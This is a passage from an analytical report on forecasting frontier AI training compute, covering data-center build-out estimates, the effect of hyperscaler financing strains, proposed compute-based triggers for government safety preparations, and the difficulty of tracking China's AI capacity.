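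Having enough computing capacity for a large training run does not show that one will happen. OpenAI had more capacity than ever when it trained GPT-5, but chose a smaller run than it had used for GPT-4.5. xAI rented its Colossus 1 data center to a competitor.

The ceiling is also less firm for one developer than for the world. Anthropic raised its ceiling by renting Colossus 1 rather than building a data center, and a developer may be able to connect several sites for one run. A company's ceiling should therefore include the capacity it could plausibly rent or connect, and planners should recheck it every few months.

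### A worked example

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster wants to know how much computing power a hypothetical developer will have in December 2028. The developer runs 1,000 megawatts of IT power and has plans for another 6,100.

| Stage | Promised by December 2028 (MW) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running now | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Under construction, due by the end of 2027 | 1,400 | 1,100 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
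| Under construction, due evenly through 2028 | 1,200 | 100 | 250 | 800 |
| Announced by an established developer, due in 2028 | 1,500 | 300 | 600 | 1,050 |
| Speculative | 2,000 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Not yet announced | 0 | 0 | 250 | 750 |
| Total | 7,100 | 2,500 | 3,600 | 5,400 |

Sites due in 2027 have a year to spare, so nearly all of them should be ready. For those due during 2028, the table applies delays of 11 months, nine and a half months, and four months. At 100 megawatts a month, a delay of nine and a half months means only the first 250 megawatts arrive in time. The figures in the announced and speculative rows are judgments based on the discount rates for late and abandoned projects. The last row covers capacity that nobody has heard of yet, such as rented sites and converted factories. Leaving it out will tend to make a two-year forecast too low.

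The next step converts power to chips. The running sites hold older hardware, with about 900 H100e per megawatt, which is close to OpenAI's average at the end of 2025. The estimate uses 1,700 for new sites, which is Abilene's figure plus roughly a year of improvement.

| | Low | Central | High | Everything on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing in December 2028 (H100e) | 3.5 million | 5.3 million | 8.4 million | 11.3 million |
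| Growth per year from 0.9 million | 2.0 times | 2.4 times | 3.1 times | 3.5 times |

A forecaster who took every promise at face value would expect about twice the central estimate.

Estimating the largest run requires three more guesses. The central case assumes that the run uses 15% of the developer's chips (plausible range 5–40%) for 120 days (90–180) at 25% utilization (15–35%), which allows for some reinforcement learning. With 8-bit numbers, the central case comes to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

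Multiplying all the low values together and all the high values together would give a 90-fold range, but the errors are unlikely to all point the same way. If they are independent, a more sensible range is about 1.2 × 10^27 to 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. The share of chips used for the run accounts for more than two-thirds of the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, while the developer's total capacity accounts for only about an eighth. A credible statement from the developer about how it divides its chips would therefore narrow the range a lot, but better satellite photographs would help very little.

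Suppose a forecaster assumed that every data center would open on time and expected a milestone in December 2028. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute grows 2.4 times a year instead of 3.5, progress slows to about 70% of the assumed pace. That delays the milestone by ten months, to October 2029, with a range of three to 21 months. A forecaster who gives the model only half the weight, because AI may be speeding up research on its own, should move the date by about five months.

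By the same method, a single announcement should change the forecast only slightly. If an established developer announces another gigawatt for 2028, the central estimate rises by 400 megawatts, or about 0.7 million H100e. At full weight, that moves a milestone two years away about six weeks earlier. This slightly overstates the effect, because the table already allowed for some unannounced capacity.

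### If investment falls

From 2023 to early 2026, the five largest hyperscalers' cash capex grew by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, grew by about 23%. Epoch AI calculated that capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and it did. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of the year and took in $542.9 billion from operations. Capex had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011.

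Epoch AI's trend lines had capital spending overtaking operating cash flow around the start of 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of that year at Meta. Both companies got there sooner. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was already negative in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta's turned negative in the third. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, points out that Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities. The companies aren't running out of money, but further growth in spending now depends on investors' willingness to fund it. The five companies have already made the easiest savings, cutting share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion.

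If investors stopped supplying money, the hyperscalers could still spend what their operations earn, which is about $724 billion at an annual rate and close to their 2026 capex. Dividends would take a little of that. A financing freeze alone would therefore leave their spending roughly flat. Spending would collapse only if their revenue also fell or their managers lost faith in AI.

Developers and smaller cloud companies have fewer financial resources to fall back on. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic's suppliers borrowed nearly $50 billion for a building program Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of those systems, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion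 of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection, is last in line for repayment, and pays 8.5%.

Another $15.2 billion is for five data centers with 1,428 megawatts of IT power. That is $10.6 billion per gigawatt, not far below the $12 billion that Epoch AI estimates for buildings, land and utility works, so lenders are paying for nearly all of the construction. The largest site has only 430 megawatts, so the money adds much more to Anthropic's total computing capacity than to the size of the largest training run it could do in one place.

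Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. But The Information called capital the main bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Both could be right, because those three companies have to borrow without a company like Google or Broadcom backing every deal. Epoch AI's study also dates from August, before sentiment about financing changed.

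On November 5, two days after the Democrats won the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, which left it nearly 12% below its October record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, linked the fall to voters' rejection of data centers in local ballots. Investors were thus reacting to two risks, more expensive borrowing and fewer permits, and share prices alone don't show how much each contributed to the fall.

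Pauses in data-center construction could have a modest effect on the supply of computing. UBS analysts estimated that pauses could put around 30% of the US capacity due to open in 2028 at risk, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Suppose the whole world lost that share of its 2028 additions, in a year when the stock of computing would otherwise grow 2.5-fold. Those additions would have made up 60% of the year-end total, so losing 30% of them would leave the total 18% smaller. At that rate of growth, the loss would amount to a delay of less than three months.

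Buildings already under construction delay the effect of a downturn. A developer that has paid for half a site usually gains by finishing it, and Microsoft alone had about $199 billion of construction and purchase commitments due by June 2027. At Abilene's pace, a site started in January 2027 would support a model released around the end of 2028, so a decision not to build it would not affect model releases until then. Chip orders can fall sooner, since chips have shorter lead times and make up much of the cost. A building with power but no chips would be an early sign of a downturn.

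Existing data centers will also keep running. A one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so an owner would shut one down only under severe financial pressure. Because the old chips stay in use, even flat spending increases the total stock of computing power. The table sets the stock at the end of 2026 to 100 and assumes that 60 of that was added during the year and that computing per dollar improves by 35% a year. It does not subtract retired chips.

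| Annual spending after 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises enough for 2.5-fold growth in computing | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| Stays flat | 181 | 290 | 438 |
| Falls by half and stays there | 141 | 195 | 269 |

If spending stays flat, computing nearly triples in two years. Growth still slows, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress during 2028 would be about half as fast as in the first row. Even if spending halved, the world would have almost twice as much computing by the end of 2028.

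Training compute could fall much faster than data-center capacity. A developer short of cash can move chips from research to paying customers within weeks, and outsiders would see no change at the site. After a funding crash, forecasters should lower their estimates of the next training runs sooner than their estimates of capacity. Safety planners should be slower to relax, because the chips would still be there when funding returned.

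### What a usable trigger would specify

A trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that starts an action when a measurement passes a set threshold. A government might use one to decide when to hire more model evaluators or tighten security requirements. Without such a rule, officials must debate what each new announcement means, usually when they have the least time to do so. The table lists one proposed trigger for speeding up preparations and one for slowing them down.

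| | Speed up | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Computing in operation at the largest single site | New AI computing sold worldwide each quarter |
| Source | Epoch AI's data-center database | Epoch AI's chip-sales database |
| Threshold | 3 million H100e | Below the level of a year earlier, two quarters in a row |
| Confirming evidence | A company statement or thermal image showing that the site is running, and a named frontier developer using it | Lower capex guidance after removing accounting changes, and lower server sales |
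| Reversal | The estimate falls below 2.5 million for two updates in a row, or the developer gives up the site | One quarter above the previous peak |

Neither trigger relies mainly on dollars, because lease accounting and memory prices can change spending figures without changing the number of chips.

The threshold of 3 million H100e is about twice the record in late November 2026. If Epoch AI's seven-month doubling trend holds, a site would reach it around July 2027. A 90-day run on the whole site, at 16-bit precision and 35% utilization, would use about 8 × 10^27 FLOP. If the trigger is met well before July, the build-out is ahead of trend, and forecasters can use the date.

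Meta's Prometheus data center shows why a trigger needs both confirmation and a rule for reversal. Epoch AI later cut its first estimate for the site by almost half, so a trigger set at 700,000 H100e would have gone off by mistake on the first estimate. Thermal images, the kind of confirmation listed in the table, might have prevented that. Setting the reversal threshold below the trigger keeps a small revision from switching a program on and off.

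Triggers also have to leave enough time to act. xAI released Grok 3 only five and a half months after Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100e, so a trigger based on working chips comes too late for anything that takes a year, such as passing a law or building a testing team. Expensive or restrictive measures can wait for confirmation, but slow, cheap preparations should start at an earlier sign, such as finished roofs at a site large enough to cross the threshold. At Abilene, the first roof was complete at least a year before GPT-5.5.

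A planner should not relax immediately when the slow-down trigger goes off, since existing sites and those near completion can support larger training runs for about two more years. Planners also should not rely on compute triggers alone. The biggest change in timeline forecasts in 2026 came from an estimate of how fast one company was doing research, so a sensible plan would include a separate trigger for research speed, ideally based on measurements that outside evaluators have checked.

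### The blind spot in China

These methods work best in the United States, where companies publish accounts and satellite analysts know what to look for. They are much harder to apply elsewhere. For Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate a capacity of 81,000 H100e, with a nearly fourfold 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

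They found four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips, about 286 megawatts in total. Water vapor above one cooling tower and colored "ghosts" around moving fans suggested that buildings were running. From Huawei's estimated sales, and assuming a four-month gap between sale and use, they estimated that the chips were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of an older chip.

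Converting power to compute at American rates would overstate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of the working buildings at 170 megawatts. At Abilene's rate, that would be 211,000 H100e, 2.6 times too many.

Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI sites, but Colossus 2 has at least 14 times as much computing power. Horinger is planned to reach only 141,000 H100e in early 2028. A trigger set at 3 million H100e would therefore not go off for China, even if a Chinese developer trained a dangerous model.

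Other usual sources are missing for China too. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the country's data-center capacity and rents nearly all of it, but it is private and files no public accounts. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published estimates of China's total capacity differ 15-fold. Chinese builders routinely finish 100-megawatt facilities in under 12 months, which leaves less warning than at most American sites. Chinese companies also rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western cloud providers, which a tracker would count as someone else's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing without something like a know-your-customer rule requiring cloud companies to identify who rents their chips.

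For China, chip supply gives a better ceiling on training compute than the size of any site. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is so short of high-bandwidth memory that smuggling in ten times its domestic supply in 2028 would raise its output to only about 11% of Nvidia's. Planners can combine a limit like that with estimates of imported, smuggled and rented chips. The total will be rough, and the number of rented chips is the part most likely to change without warning.
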